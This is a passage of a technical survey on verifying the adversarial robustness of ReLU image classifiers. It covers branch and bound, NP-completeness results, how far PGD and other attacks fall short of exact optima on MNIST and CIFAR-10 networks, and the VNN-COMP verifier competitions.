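The largest margin is −0.02, at δ = 0.05, so the image is robust. Interval arithmetic bounds the first ReLU above by 0.1 and the second below by 0, which gives an upper bound of 0.08 on the margin. The relaxation replaces the first ReLU with the line 0.5δ + 0.05, which lowers the bound to 0.03, but both bounds are positive, so neither proves that the image is robust.

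Branch and bound splits the problem by whether a unit is active. If the first unit is inactive, δ is at most 0 and the margin is −0.12. If it is active, its output is exactly δ and the relaxed maximum is −0.02. Both bounds are negative, which proves robustness. With more units, the method keeps splitting every part whose bound is positive until it has excluded them all, found a successful perturbation or run out of time. A gradient attack that starts at a negative δ stays there, because the gradient is zero, and returns a margin of −0.12. The true maximum lies between −0.12 and the proven bound of −0.02.

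Without branching, the bounds can be weak. Tjeng and colleagues compared certified lower bounds on the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation with the exact value, using small MNIST networks not trained for verification. The best bound was less than half the exact value, and the gap was larger for deeper networks.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

The previous section covered Sinha and colleagues' proof that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that even deciding whether any untargeted adversarial example exists within an ℓ∞ budget is NP-complete. A proposed example can be checked quickly by running the network on it. But an algorithm that always quickly found an example, or showed that there was none, could be used to solve quickly every other problem whose solutions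 are quick to check, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof uses the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then "a and b" is max(0, a + b − 1), "a or b" is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), and "not a" is 1 − a. One can therefore build a classifier whose label changes exactly when a formula is true. Finding an adversarial example for this classifier means finding values that make the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. (A full proof also has to deal with pixel values strictly between 0 and 1.)

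The theorem concerns the worst case. Marro and Lombardi choose the networks in the proof to encode formulas, without considering how likely training is to produce them, and leave the average case open. The problem is known to be easy for some restricted classifiers. For example, a 2019 algorithm finds an adversarial example or proves robustness in polynomial time for classifiers that threshold a degree-two polynomial.

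The theorem also does not determine how close an attack gets to the optimum. The problem would still be NP-complete even if an attack came within a few per cent of the smallest distance on every network in use.

### Comparisons with the smallest distance

Carlini and colleagues made one of the first such comparisons in 2017. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units and was 97% accurate. They took ten images and all nine wrong labels for each, which gave 90 targeted problems per setting, and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack before searching for the optimum with Reluplex. They repeated this for a second network, trained on adversarial examples. The table covers only the problems that Reluplex solved:

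| Network | Norm | Solved | Attack's mean distance | Smallest mean distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the second row because it has only six cases. They conclude that iterative attacks come close to the optimum.

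The solved cases may not be typical. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.063 over all 90 problems but 0.042 over the 38 solved ones, so Reluplex tended to finish when an adversarial example was nearby. On the unsolved problems, the search reduced the distance but ran out of time before establishing the minimum, so the true gap is unknown.

In many individual cases the optimal perturbation was 30 or 40% smaller than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues attribute these gaps to local minima. Gradient descent found the optimum when its starting point was moved slightly from the original image towards the optimal example, but small random moves did not help much. The failures clustered by image. For one image of a 9, the optimal perturbations were 21 to 47% smaller than the attack's across the target labels. In such cases, gradient descent initially moved away from the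 optimum for most targets.

The attack still gave a good estimate of how much adversarial training helped. On the 35 ℓ∞ problems that Reluplex solved for both networks, the mean smallest distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's mean distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

Marro and Lombardi later found smaller gaps by combining attacks. They ran seven on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and kept the shortest successful perturbation for each image. On average, it was between 2.04% and 4.65% longer than the exact optimum. The distance found by the attacks explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact distance, so one could correct the estimate for similar networks, although this would not prove the exact distance for any single image.

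These percentages measure distance. They do not show how far the attack's loss at a fixed budget is below the maximum, but they do show which budgets are affected. If the smallest successful perturbation has size 0.038 and the attack finds one of size 0.042, the attack gives the wrong answer only for budgets between those values.

### Missed adversarial examples at a fixed budget

Tjeng and colleagues counted how many vulnerable images PGD misses. In the table, "PGD error" is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under PGD, and "exact search" is the share for which their solver found an adversarial example. "Proven limit" is the largest share that could be vulnerable, given the solver's proofs. All budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. "Certified" training minimises a proven upper bound on the loss.

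| Network | ε | Clean error | PGD error | Exact search | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,804 units, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% |
| MNIST, 400 units, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
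| MNIST, 4,804 units, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| MNIST, 500 units, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 6,244 units, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 107,496 units, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% |

The solver reached a definite answer for every image in the rows where the last two columns agree. The first four rows use the same architecture, trained separately for each budget. PGD's shortfall grows from 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1 to 9.76 at ε = 0.4.

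Subtracting the clean error shows PGD's failures more clearly, because images the network already misclassifies need no attack. PGD found about 89% of the vulnerable, correctly classified images at ε = 0.1, but only 57% at ε = 0.4.

PGD mostly missed images whose smallest successful perturbation was only just within budget. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the choice of starting point. With one random start, PGD succeeds if its steps lead from there to an adversarial example, and such starting points are likely to be rarer when few perturbations within budget succeed. If they make up 5% of the feasible set, 20 independent random starts all fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

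Tjeng and colleagues point out that a defence could exploit this weakness by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just within the perturbation budget. The network would look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable.

The gap between attack and proof does not depend only on the number of units. The undecided share was 16 percentage points for the network with 500 units and 0.3 for the one with 107,496. On the smaller network, about 298 units per image could switch state, and the solver could not rule out any wrong class in advance. The larger network had 1,906 such units per image, but the solver ruled out about seven classes in advance on average. Its clean error also reduced the share of images that needed a search to 27%.

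Small changes to a network can make it much easier to verify. In the 500-unit network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. Clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the undecided share fell from about 16% to 3%.

An exact method that runs out of time can also find fewer adversarial examples than PGD. On the first network in the table, the commercial solver Gurobi determined whether each image had an adversarial example within the limit of 20 minutes per image. With the free solver GLPK, the search found adversarial examples for 3.50% of images, fewer than PGD's 4.11%, and could not rule out an error as high as 7.30%.

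### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers now compete every year on shared problems. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its problem sets included image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a VGG-16 network and vision transformers, all far larger than the network that Carlini and colleagues studied.

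The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines relaxation with branch and bound. It passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer on a graphics processor and tightens them by gradient ascent. When it splits on a unit's state, it adds the resulting constraint to the bound calculation. It also adds linear constraints that exclude parts of the relaxed problem, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

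A tool scores 10 points for a valid counterexample or a correct proof, 0 if it runs out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. A tool that almost proves an image robust therefore scores the same as one that makes no progress. The score doesn't measure the gap between the best attack and the proven limit on unsettled problems, which is the quantity in Tjeng and colleagues' last two columns.

Rounding errors can also affect the answer when M is close to zero. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove robustness while another found an accepted counterexample slightly outside the budget. In 2026 the input had to meet its constraints exactly. If the output missed its target by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the result did not count against a tool that had claimed a proof. For example, if M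 is −0.00005, the image is robust, but a perturbation that attains M can still earn full points as a counterexample.

### When the optimum is unknown

When complete verifiers cannot handle a network, robust accuracy can still be bounded from both sides. Liang and colleagues note that attacks tend to overestimate it and upper bounds on the margin underestimate it. The quality of the attack estimate depends on the strength of the attack, and published comparisons of attacks can be misleading. *AttackBench* (2024) finds that papers on new attacks use different set-ups and different numbers of queries to the network, which can unfairly favour one attack. It therefore gives every attack the same maximum number of queries and scores how close each comes to the optimal solution. It also identifies implementation errors that prevent many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all.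 Where nobody has computed the optimum, this kind of score can only compare an attack with the best known solution.

Some attacks stop too early. Liang and colleagues ran two components of AutoAttack past their default limits, for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks often found their best values after the default limit, and even the longer runs may have been too short for some images. The number of steps needed varied by image, so no single limit suits all of them.

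Liang and colleagues instead use a general-purpose solver, PyGRANSO, that estimates how far the current point is from stationarity and from meeting the constraints. It stops when both estimates fall below a tolerance, which they set at 0.01, or when it reaches a step limit. The tolerance test identifies runs that ended early, but a run that passes may still have stopped at a local maximum. Continuing an unfinished run can raise the loss on many images, but it lowers the measured robust accuracy only if the margin on some of them changes from negative to positive.
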